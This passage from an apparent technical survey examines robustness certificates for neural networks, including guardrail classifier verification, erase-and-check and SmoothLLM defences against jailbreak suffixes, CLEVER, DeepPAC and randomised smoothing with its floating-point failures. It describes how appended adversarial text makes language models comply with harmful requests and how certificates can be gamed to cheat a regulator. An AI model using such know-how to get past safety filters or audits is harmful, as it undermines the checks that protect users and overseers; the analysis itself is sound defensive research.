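When the gap is positive, the embedding moves less under every harmless edit on the list than under every significant one. An embedding that gives all texts the same vector has a gap of zero, so it doesn't pass. The certificate covers only a finite list that anyone can read, so it doesn't protect a user's own wording unless that wording is on the list. The paper states that this is not a guarantee about meaning.

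### Proofs about the inside of larger models

Verifying the embedding along with the classifier would close part of the gap. But according to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifier can handle at most tens of millions of parameters, and the basic version of BERT, a small language model by current standards, has 110 million.

Newer methods go somewhat further. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certificates for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. A certificate means that the token (a word or piece of a word) the model ranks as most likely to follow a prompt stays the same for all vectors within a distance ε of the prompt's own. At ε = 0.002, the method certified 20 of the 50 prompts tested.

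Changing one word replaces one vector with another from a fixed table of 50,257. If no two vectors in the table lie within 0.002 of each other, the original prompt is the only text in the certified region. The certificate then covers infinitely many vectors but only one text, and running the model once on that text would show which token it predicts next.

The method may also be unsound. It relies on a safety factor, and a factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the prompts but allowed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, 450 checks on 150 different inputs found no false certificates. That is good evidence but not proof, since finding none on 150 random inputs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

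*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a sound method that computes tighter bounds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The method verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and its advantage grew with the depth of the network.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid the depth problem by verifying only a model's last layer. They trained three guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content, from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew boxes around the vectors that reached the last layer. That layer computes a weighted sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1, which rises with the sum. For a single weighted sum, interval bounds give the exact minimum over a box. If this minimum gives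 a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box.

The calculation takes almost no time. All three classifiers failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones, because some of the toxic texts inside the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. A box that contains a misclassified text cannot pass, so running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the failures without a verifier.

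Even a successful proof would not have covered most toxic prompts for the largest model. When the researchers built Llama's box from 9,900 texts, only 23% of 100 held-out texts fell inside it.

### Probabilities over a model of the prompts

Kezins and colleagues also gave each classifier a probabilistic certificate. They fitted one or more Gaussian distributions, the multidimensional form of the bell curve, to the toxic texts' vectors. For a single Gaussian, the weighted sum in the last layer then follows an ordinary bell curve with some mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that a random draw from it exceeds the threshold t is

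1 − Φ((t − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is at most z.

This is a precise statement about the fitted distribution, which stands in for real prompts. Comparing the certificates with the classifiers' results on 100 toxic test texts shows how much the two can differ.

| Classifier | Certified probability | Toxic test texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% |
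| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |

GPT-2 has the best certificates of the three models but did worst on the test. The sample of a hundred texts is small, and because the researchers also used it to choose the thresholds, the right-hand column may make the models look better than they are. Still, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain BERT's 31-point gap. The fit for Llama also ignores correlations between the coordinates, because 10,000 texts are too few to estimate them all. None of the figures applies to an attacker, who would not draw prompts at random from a distribution of ordinary toxic texts.

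### Guarantees about prompts themselves

Two defences from 2023 offer guarantees about text that an attacker adds to a prompt. Attackers sometimes append odd characters to a harmful request so that a language model will comply with it. One of them, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on versions with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

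If the attacker has appended at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. Therefore

share of harmful requests caught under attack ≥ share the filter catches without an attack.

This holds for a filter of any size. The covered set consists of real prompts, each made up of a harmful request the filter recognises followed by any sequence of up to d tokens. It doesn't include requests that the attacker has reworded, translated or hidden inside a story, because erasing the end of such a prompt doesn't restore a version the filter recognises.

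Covering additions anywhere in the prompt requires far more checks. With a prompt of 100 tokens and up to three additions, there are 166,751 ways to choose which tokens to erase. More checks also produce more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors would overlap, so the true figure should be lower.

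SmoothLLM, the other defence, makes many copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that the attack's added text stops working once at least k of its characters have changed.

The value of k matters a great deal. Suppose the added text has 100 characters and each has a 10% chance of changing. If k = 5, the attack fails in about 98% of the copies, so the majority is almost certainly safe. If k = 20, it fails in only about 0.2% of them. A string of odd characters may well be fragile enough for k = 5, but a persuasive request in plain English may not be, since a language model can often understand a sentence with many typos. The model's developers can't enforce the assumption, because the attacker chooses the text.

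Other work estimates how often random changes to the input cause errors, without assuming an attacker. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) builds on RoMA, a method that samples altered inputs and measures the model's confidence in its second choice, which shows how close the answer is to changing. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it can be used on models of any size, but the model must choose from a fixed set of answers.

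A failure rate of this kind is useful for typos and transmission errors, which aren't chosen to make the model fail. It offers much less protection against an attacker, who searches for failures and needs to find only one. If 1,000 random variations of a prompt cause no error, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For the sentence with 9²⁰ versions, that could still leave more than 10¹⁶ that fail.

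## The CLEVER score: an estimate read as a guarantee

Sampling can also estimate the distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. An attack gives only an upper limit on that distance, and in 2018 verifiers could not handle networks for large photographs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score that needs neither an attack nor a verifier, called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

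The score starts from a correct theorem. Let m(x0) be the margin at the input x0, and let L be the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within a distance R. As with the Lipschitz certificates described earlier, dividing the margin by the slope gives a distance within which the answer can't change:

min(m(x0)/L, R).

With more than two classes, the calculation compares the chosen class with each rival and keeps the smallest result. L only has to be valid near one input.

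L is hard to find for a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimated it:

1. They chose 1,024 random points within R of the image, computed the slope at each, and kept the steepest.
2. They repeated this 500 times.
3. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper end, to the 500 values, and used its upper end as the estimate of L.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. The curve fitted the sampled slopes well for nearly all images, but that is weak evidence about a region that no sample reached.

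### A steep region that the samples miss

Consider a network with one input and the margin

m(x) = 0.4 − 0.5x − 5,000·[ReLU(x − 0.3) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.3001) + ReLU(x − 0.3002)].

This is the straight line 0.4 − 0.5x with a narrow notch. The margin drops from 0.25 to −0.25 between x = 0.3 and x = 0.3001, and returns to the line by x = 0.3002. At x0 = 0 the margin is 0.4, and the nearest point where the answer changes is just past x = 0.3.

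With R = 1, the samples come from the range −1 to 1, and the notch takes up 0.01% of that range. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 random samples all miss the notch. If they do, every sampled slope is 0.5, and the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, more than twice the true distance. If a sample lands in the notch, the estimated slope is about 5,000 and the score falls to about 0.00008, which is safe but far below the true distance.

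CLEVER's full set of 512,000 samples would almost certainly hit this notch but miss a notch one-millionth as wide. The problem is harder for images, because their thousands of inputs leave far more space to cover.

Some scores in the original experiments were too high. Weng and colleagues also attacked the images they scored, and a successful attack at a distance below the score proves that the score is not a lower limit. In Euclidean distance, this happened for up to 25% of the images with Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, and for at most 4% with two other networks. The researchers noted that the differences were fairly small. When they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, no attack succeeded below the score for any of these three networks.

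For some smaller networks, even the average score exceeded the average distance of a successful attack. This happened in five of the 33 Euclidean comparisons.

| Network | Class the attack aimed for | Average attack distance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, capped ReLUs | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| Digits, capped ReLUs | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| Digits, capped ReLUs | Second most likely | 1.404 | 1.583 |
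| Digits, one hidden layer | Second most likely | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Second most likely | 0.262 | 0.599 |

### Gradient masking

Some defences make these errors much more likely through gradient masking, which makes a network's slopes useless to an attacker, for example by setting them to zero almost everywhere. The counterexamples remain, but attacks that follow the slope no longer find them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats masking as a matter of degree.

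 When researchers suspect masking, according to that 2022 paper, they usually have to design a stronger attack by hand, which takes time.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that masking defeats CLEVER too. Take any fragile network g and round its inputs first with the staircase function

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to a whole number and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. With c = 255, the rounding hardly affects an ordinary image. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so random samples of g(h(x)) find a slope of zero. The score then takes its maximum value, R, although the network is about as fragile as before.

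CLEVER's theorem doesn't apply to functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theorem does cover. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them all. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect, for instance when a slope is so small that the computer stores it as zero. Goodfellow concluded that an estimate of a bound shouldn't be treated as a bound. CLEVER gives no warning when its estimate fails in these ways, so a user can't tell from a high score whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong.

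Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they meant the score for developers who know how their network processes its input. Such a developer can run the staircase as usual but ignore it when computing slopes, because h(x) is close to x. They tested this on a photograph classifier with two masking defences, coarser brightness steps and JPEG compression. The scores were 19% to 28% lower than without the defences, so masking no longer inflated them.

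They concluded that this resolved Goodfellow's concerns, but it answers only one of them. Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it. The reply offers no way to detect masking that the user doesn't know about, and the method still estimates the steepest slope from samples.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the substitute slopes, because it needs the slopes of the network that actually runs. The coarser brightness steps in the test were 32 levels apart. Suppose a pixel has brightness 31, which the defence rounds down to 0, and the network's answer changes once the rounded value exceeds 16. The substitute slopes can give a distance of 16 levels to a changed answer. But raising the pixel by one level, to 32, raises the rounded value to 32 and changes the answer.

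The same paper introduced a second score, which uses the slope at the image itself and the greatest curvature nearby. It sometimes gives a larger distance, but it estimates the curvature by sampling and so has the same weakness.

### How good the estimates are

For small networks, a slower method can compute the steepest slope exactly, so CLEVER's estimate can be checked directly. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) did this for networks that distinguish ones from sevens. CLEVER's estimate of the slope was 37% too low on average, and an error of that size makes the score about 1.6 times too large. Taking the steepest slope among randomly chosen points gave an estimate 42% too low, so CLEVER's statistical fit corrected little of the sampling error. On artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high. A score that is 1.6 times too large may still be below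 the true distance, because the theorem's bound is conservative, but this is not guaranteed.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found smaller errors for networks with a single input, where CLEVER's estimates were about 1% too low on average. At one point during training, however, CLEVER estimated the slope at about 127 when the true value was 2.45. Only the exact method showed that this was an error and not a real change in the network.

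Weng and colleagues showed that the score is practical for large networks and often agrees with strong attacks. For instance, capping the ReLUs of a CIFAR-10 network lowered both the score and the attack distance. CLEVER is therefore useful for a first comparison of similar networks. But the same defence on the digits network raised the average score for the least likely class from 1.257 to 3.312, while the attack distance went from 2.377 to 2.349. The attack results don't support reading the higher score as a large gain in robustness. A capped ReLU is flat above its cap, so masking may partly explain the discrepancy.

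Later papers describe the score cautiously. *LipBaB* (2021) calls it a heuristic, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as a way to estimate robustness.

### Verifying a fitted model

Another approach is to sample the network's scores, fit a simple model to them and verify that model. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepPAC, a tool that does this. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

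For each rival class, DeepPAC fits a linear function m̃ to the margin and finds a tolerance λ large enough to cover the error at every sample. It reports the network as robust if m̃(x) − λ is positive throughout the perturbation set. This is easy to check because a linear function is lowest when each input is at whichever end of its range lowers the result. The straight line through x0 in the opening example had no such tolerance.

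The guarantee is

P(|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − ρ, with confidence 1 − η.

Here x is drawn uniformly at random from the perturbation set, ρ is the share of points that may fall outside the tolerance, and η is the chance that the samples were misleading. Li and colleagues mostly used ρ = 0.01 and η = 0.001. So up to 1% of the altered images may fall outside the tolerance, with a chance of up to one in 1,000 that more than 1% do.

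The number of samples needed is at least

(2/ρ)·(ln(1/η) + v),

where v is the number of quantities to fit. The notched network needs two for the line and one for λ, which gives 1,982 samples. Suppose the perturbation set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The notch takes up 0.02% of it, and all the samples miss it with a probability of about 67%. DeepPAC then recovers the line 0.4 − 0.5x exactly, with λ = 0 and a lowest margin of 0.15, and reports the network as robust. The guarantee holds, since 99.98% of the inputs lie on the line, but the answer at x = 0.3001 is wrong.

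### Average case and worst case

A failure rate of 1% offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one failing input and can search for it deliberately. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 colour values can change by up to 1 in either direction, and the margin falls by the sum of the changes. Raising every value by 1 lowers the margin by 3,072, but random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 32. If the margin starts at 307, a random change has less than a one in a billion billion chance of altering the answer. An attacker who follows the margin's slope can alter it by raising every value by about 0.1, a tenth of the permitted change.

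Li and colleagues found the same difference when they compared DeepPAC with PROVERO, a tool that estimates the share of failing inputs without fitting a model. With the same 1% error rate and 99.9% confidence, PROVERO usually reported robustness to changes of more than 100 brightness steps out of 255, but a standard attack found counterexamples with smaller changes.

DeepPAC does much better, because its linear model can learn which direction lowers the margin. Its distances mostly fell between those that a sound verifier could prove and those at which the attack succeeded. It also found a real counterexample in a commercial image recognition service, which labelled a slightly altered dandelion as "sky". But its formal guarantee still permits some exceptions, and an attacker can choose those inputs.

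If the changes are random, as with some sensor noise, the average case may be the right measure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adds that worst-case robustness reduces ordinary accuracy and can require an arbitrarily large number of training examples. For some problems, a requirement that allows a small share of failures needs no more examples than ordinary training and barely reduces accuracy.

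### How recent papers word their claims

Several recent papers explicitly present their results as estimates. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, write that their measure "with high probability, suggests an upper bound" on a network's average squared error. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) warns that even many tests leave a non-negligible chance of an error larger than any seen so far. The subtitle of *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) uses the phrase "a conservative risk estimator".

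*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) criticises earlier probabilistic methods for relying on approximations that may overestimate robustness, and proposes exact statistical tests instead. An exact test removes one source of error, but it still measures the probability of failure rather than whether a failure exists.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) makes the stronger claim of "probabilistic guarantees on verification soundness" with at least 99% confidence. Its method uses sampling inside an ordinary verifier. A sound verifier draws its chords between proven limits on each ReLU's input, but this method draws them between the lowest and highest values seen in random samples. The sampled range can never be wider than the true one, so any error overstates the network's robustness.

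They offer two guarantees. One covers only a chosen share of the perturbation set, such as 99.9%. The other covers the whole set by widening each sampled range with extreme value theory, but, much like CLEVER, it assumes that the most extreme values follow a particular pattern. In their small example, the widened range for the network's output reached only 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. They therefore combine sampling with a relaxation, whose slack can absorb such errors. In that example, the final range contained the true one.

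The method certified distances up to 3.62 times those of CROWN, an older sound verifier. Some of that gain may be real robustness that CROWN was too imprecise to prove, and some may come from sampled ranges that were too narrow. In a check on one digit network, the sampled ranges for all ten outputs contained the exact ranges, which is reassuring.

The 99% figure needs care when the method uses branch and bound. If N is the number of ReLUs and p is the allowed chance of error for each end of a range, the stated confidence is

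1 − 2Np.

The method splits the problem into pieces and draws new samples for each one, which adds new chances of error. The formula has no term for the number of pieces, so after many splits the real confidence could be lower than stated.

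## Randomised smoothing: certificates computed from samples

CLEVER and DeepPAC use samples to assess a fixed network, and those samples can miss a narrow fault. Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common prediction, so a fault that alters few of those predictions has almost no effect on the result.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into a certificate for networks of any size. Their procedure has four steps:

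1. Make 100 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The network's most frequent answer on these copies becomes the candidate class.
2. Run the network on another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate class. The calculation accepts a chance of 0.001 that the true probability is below p.
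4. If p is above one half, report the class and the certified radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard bell-curve variable is below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 in Euclidean distance. If the network assigns exactly 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63.

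The formula comes from asking how quickly the vote can turn. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues proved that, among all networks that give the candidate a probability of p at the original image, the worst case is one whose classes meet at a flat boundary facing the direction of the move. Even then, the candidate's probability after the move is at least

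Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a move of 0.3 can lower the candidate's probability from 90% to 75% at worst. Lowering it to 50%, where the majority can change, takes a move of at least 0.64. Certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about the network than p.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If the network gives the same answer for all n copies, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/n), because a smaller probability would produce that result less than once in 1,000 attempts. For n = 100,000, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. With σ = 0.5, the radius can't exceed about 1.9, even if the network gives the same answer to every possible image. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

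More noise raises this ceiling but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, with a noise level of σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, and accuracy on unaltered images was 67%. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. The paper also lists 19% at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5, but the ceiling at that noise level is 1.9, so the entry probably belongs to a higher one. For scale, a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 colour values by 8 brightness steps each.

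### The vote and the network underneath

The certificate covers the majority vote. It does not cover the network that casts the votes, which can be much more fragile.

The notched network from the discussion of CLEVER shows the difference. CLEVER could give it a score of 0.8 at x = 0, which would be wrong because the network gives wrong answers in the notch just past x = 0.3. The network's other answers up to x = 0.8 are right. With noise of σ = 0.5, about 94.5% of the noisy copies of x = 0 get the right answer, and fewer than one in 10,000 land in the notch. The certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.945) ≈ 0.8, which is correct for the majority answer. At x = 0.3001 the network gives the wrong answer, but most noisy copies of that input still get the right one.

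A developer who certifies the vote but then runs the network only once per image to save time loses the guarantee. Certifying an ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Classifying one by a vote of 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, but a vote that small can differ from the majority over all possible noise. Their prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly even. The certificate still holds there, but the system may give no answer.

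The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so rounding inside it can't invalidate the certificate, as long as the same program runs during certification and in deployment.

### What an error rate of 0.001 allows

Each certificate has a probability of up to 0.001 of being wrong because the sampled noise was unrepresentative. For 10,000 certified inputs, the expected number of wrong certificates is therefore at most ten. The actual number may be lower, since the formula assumes the worst possible network and the vote may be stable well beyond the reported radius.

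Someone who needs all 10,000 certificates to be right can lower the error rate for each one to 0.0000001. The chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 0.001. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, this lowers the highest possible radius only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.80. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely changed with the error rate.

The error rate applies to one run of the procedure. If a developer runs it repeatedly on the same image with fresh noise and keeps the largest radius, the chance of error grows with each run. After 1,000 runs, it could be as high as 63%.

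### Noise that varies with the input

The best noise level, σ, differs between images. An image close to the boundary between two classes needs little noise, because too much would make the vote pick the wrong class, while an image far from any boundary could tolerate more noise and have a larger certified radius. Several research groups therefore choose σ separately for each image and use that value in Cohen and colleagues' formula.

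Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the resulting certificates are not valid. The theorem compares two clouds of noisy copies that differ only in position. If an altered image gets its own noise level, its cloud also has a different size, so the theorem does not apply.

They derived the worst case, in which one class occupies a ball and the other class everything outside it. A CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, shows how badly the formula can fail. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a copy about 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7 from the original, and this distance hardly varies in so many dimensions. Suppose a network answers "dog" for everything within 26 of a certain image and "cat" for everything further away. The network will label nearly every noisy copy of that image "cat", so the procedure will usually report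 the maximum radius of 1.9.

Suppose a nearly identical image gets σ = 0.45. Its noisy copies are only about 24.9 away, inside the ball, and the classifier labels more than 99.9% of them "dog". The vote has changed almost completely, although the second image is far inside the first one's certified radius.

This network is contrived, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every network. Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far σ can fall before no certificate is possible. If p = 0.999, the noise level at any image within the radius must be at least 90.8% of the original level for handwritten digits, 95.3% for CIFAR-10 and 99.4% for ImageNet. A certificate of useful size needs the levels to be even closer.

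They examined four earlier proposals and judged three of them invalid. All three chose the best σ separately for each test image. The fourth divided the space of images into regions with one noise level each and kept every certified ball inside a single region. This makes the certificates valid, but the regions depend on the order in which images arrive. A face-recognition camera at a secure door would have to keep the same regions for as long as it was in use, because restarting it could invalidate earlier certificates.

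Súkeník and colleagues also derived a correct certificate for noise levels that change slowly. For a given σ and p, its radius is never larger than the original formula's, so using the original formula with varying noise can only overstate robustness. In their main experiments, σ could change by about 1% or 2% per unit of distance and was higher for images far from the training examples. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, varying the noise worked better than keeping it constant when the noise was low, but was generally worse at σ = 0.5. It did not significantly change ordinary accuracy or reduce the differences in accuracy between classes. For ImageNet, the calculation was numerically unstable.

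### Attacks that search among rounding errors

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most fractions in floating point, a format that rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for certified radii that rounding had made slightly too large. Their attack first finds a direction in which the network's answer changes quickly and moves the image that way. It then makes many small changes to the last stored digits of the pixel values and checks whether any resulting image within the certified radius gets a different answer.

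The smoothing experiment used a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with 2,115 test images, an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 variations per image. The attack succeeded on the following shares of certified images.

| Noise level σ | Votes of 100 copies | Votes of 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

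Most of these rates are far above 0.1%, but they are weak evidence of rounding errors. Using more copies cut the success rate at every noise level, although it should not make the arithmetic more accurate. Chance is a simpler explanation. If the right class has a 60% probability at each altered image, a vote of 100 copies goes wrong nearly 2% of the time, so at least one wrong result is almost certain among 1,000 variations with fresh noise. With 10,000 copies, such an error practically never happens at 60%, but it still happens about 2% of the time at 51%, so chance could explain the right-hand column too.

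In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) report that they could not reproduce the attack and suspect the same problem. To show that a certificate is wrong, an attacker must establish with high confidence that the majority has changed, allowing for the number of attempts. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the permitted error rate. Their proposed repair computes the radius with guaranteed upper and lower limits at each step. It reduced the attack's success to zero on linear classifiers, but they did not test it on smoothing.

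### A network that recognises rounded noise

Voráček and Hein found a much clearer failure by building networks to exploit rounding. When a computer adds noise to a number, rounding leaves traces of the original number in the result, and a network can detect them.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and let a = 0.824. A test subtracts a from an input x, adds it back and checks whether the result is x. In exact arithmetic it always is. On this computer, noisy copies of 0.824 pass. For example, adding noise of 0.0567 gives x = 0.881 after rounding, subtracting 0.824 leaves 0.057, and adding 0.824 back gives 0.881. A noisy copy of 0 can fail. If x = 0.0123, subtracting 0.824 gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812, and adding 0.824 back gives 0.012.

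Voráček and Hein used this test as a classifier that returns 1 when x passes and 0 when it fails, with a = 210/255 and ordinary computer arithmetic. With σ = 0.5, practically all of 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 passed, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The majority output is therefore 1 at the first point and 0 at the second, which is 0.82 away. Smoothing still certified a radius of 1.26 around the first point with a simple confidence bound, and 1.9 with the standard one.

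The researchers applied the same method to images by building a classifier that checks every pixel value against a stored set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they sorted into two broad classes. Smoothing certified all 1,000 images at a radius of 3, although each had a counterexample within a distance of 1. The proof of smoothing requires the noisy copies of nearby images to overlap. In floating point, the overlap for a single pixel value can be slightly incomplete, and across thousands of values almost no overlap remains.

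Voráček and Hein point out that a company could use such a network to cheat a regulator. If the company obtained the test images in advance, it could combine the detector with an ordinary network. The detector would receive excellent certificates on the test images, and the ordinary network would handle everything else.

In their repair, the classifier rounds every noisy pixel value to a whole brightness step before the network receives it, which removes the traces. The program draws these rounded values directly, using random whole numbers and precisely calculated probabilities, so it never adds floating-point noise to the image. The deployed classifier must round too, because the proof applies to the vote with rounding. On the example with 210/255, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which no longer reaches the point with the other answer.

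The repair changed very little for ordinary networks. In the main comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy with and without it differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every radius and noise level. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, for example, it was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without. The researchers found no substantial sign that published certificates for ordinary networks are wrong, though this does not prove that the certificates are correct.

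The cost in time depends on whether the program reuses its noise.

| Seconds per image | Standard | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Sharing noise across images leaves each certificate's error rate unchanged, so the expected number of errors over 10,000 images is still at most ten. But one unlucky set of noise samples can cause errors on many images at once. Shared noise is better suited to a fixed test set than to a public service, where an attacker might learn the noise and choose an image to fit it.

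The repair works best for images, whose pixel values are already whole brightness steps. For other kinds of data, a program must either do a slower calculation for each input or round the input first and subtract the rounding distance from the radius.

### Guarantees for each input and guarantees on average

Certifying by vote takes thousands of runs of the network, even without new noise for every image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a "proxy" certificate that needs only one run to decide whether to approve an answer, but it gives a weaker kind of guarantee.

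The developers collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs like those they expect in use, and run the full smoothing procedure on each. They also run the network once on a noisy copy of each input and record its confidence. They then set a confidence threshold, with an allowance for the changes an attacker could make, so that the proxy rarely approves an input that smoothing could not certify. In deployment, the proxy approves an answer if the network's confidence on one noisy copy is above the threshold.

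If the permitted error rate is 5%, the guarantee is

P(the attack changed the answer and the proxy approved it) ≤ 0.05.

The probability covers the choice of input, the noise and the choice of calibration inputs. It holds even if an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input.

With ordinary smoothing, the error rate of 0.001 applies to each input separately. Only the sampled noise can cause an error, so a second run with new noise would probably correct it. The proxy's 5% limit is an average over inputs, so the proxy can fail nearly every time on some of them. Suppose one kind of road sign makes up 2% of all images, and an attacker can always change the answer for that sign and obtain approval. If the proxy makes no mistakes on other signs, its overall error rate is 2%, well within the guarantee. The paper states that the risk can exceed the limit for rare classes, and that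 the guarantee may fail if the inputs in use differ from the calibration inputs.

The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to about 9% of its approvals could be wrong. Over 10,000 inputs, the guarantee allows an average of 500 false approvals, compared with ten for smoothing at its usual error rate.

The main comparison uses ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14.

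| Method | Inputs approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, with smoothing when it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

The paper gives the proxy's saving as a factor of 1,950, but that counts only the decision to approve an input. Choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, so the saving for the whole process is a factor of 39. The saving falls to a factor of 2.4 when smoothing handles the inputs the proxy rejects.

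The combined method appears to cover 72.35% of inputs, compared with 70.06% for smoothing alone. The difference of 2.29 percentage points equals the false-approval rate the researchers measured for the proxy. Smoothing could not certify the extra inputs, so the higher figure is not evidence of better coverage. Some of those inputs may still be robust, but nobody has proved it.

The share of inputs the proxy accepts also falls quickly as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.5, it accepts 29.01% of inputs, while smoothing certifies 54.65%. At 0.75, smoothing still certifies 45.54%, and the paper reports no result for the standard proxy.

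At the small radius where the proxy does best, smoothing can sometimes use far fewer than 2,000 runs. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.14 requires p to be above about 0.61. Once an earlier vote has chosen the label, 15 unanimous votes are enough to establish that with an error rate of 0.001. A procedure that stopped early on easy images, with a correction for checking the count repeatedly, could therefore need much less computation than the baseline in the table. The paper leaves early stopping to future work.

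The paper also compares the proxy with deterministic certificates, which take a single run. At a radius of about 0.14, the proxy's certified accuracy is 48.53%, while the best deterministic method listed reaches 41.2%. According to the paper, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and the deterministic certificate holds for every input it covers.

An average guarantee makes sense for tasks such as auditing a large collection of images or deciding which inputs need the full smoothing procedure. It offers less protection when an attacker can choose which images to submit. The guarantee accounts for an attacker altering each image, but assumes the original images arrive in their usual proportions. An attacker who finds a kind of image on which the proxy fails can submit only images of that kind.

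## Networks proved in exact arithmetic and run in floating point

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the deployed network rounds after almost every multiplication and addition. Rounding causes errors in smoothing certificates through the noise that the program adds to the image, and in most other certificates through the network's own arithmetic.

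### Rounding and the order of addition

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, and the 64-bit format keeps 53. In the 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. A program that adds 1 to 2²⁴ therefore has to round, and the standard rule takes the result back to 2²⁴. Working from left to right,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

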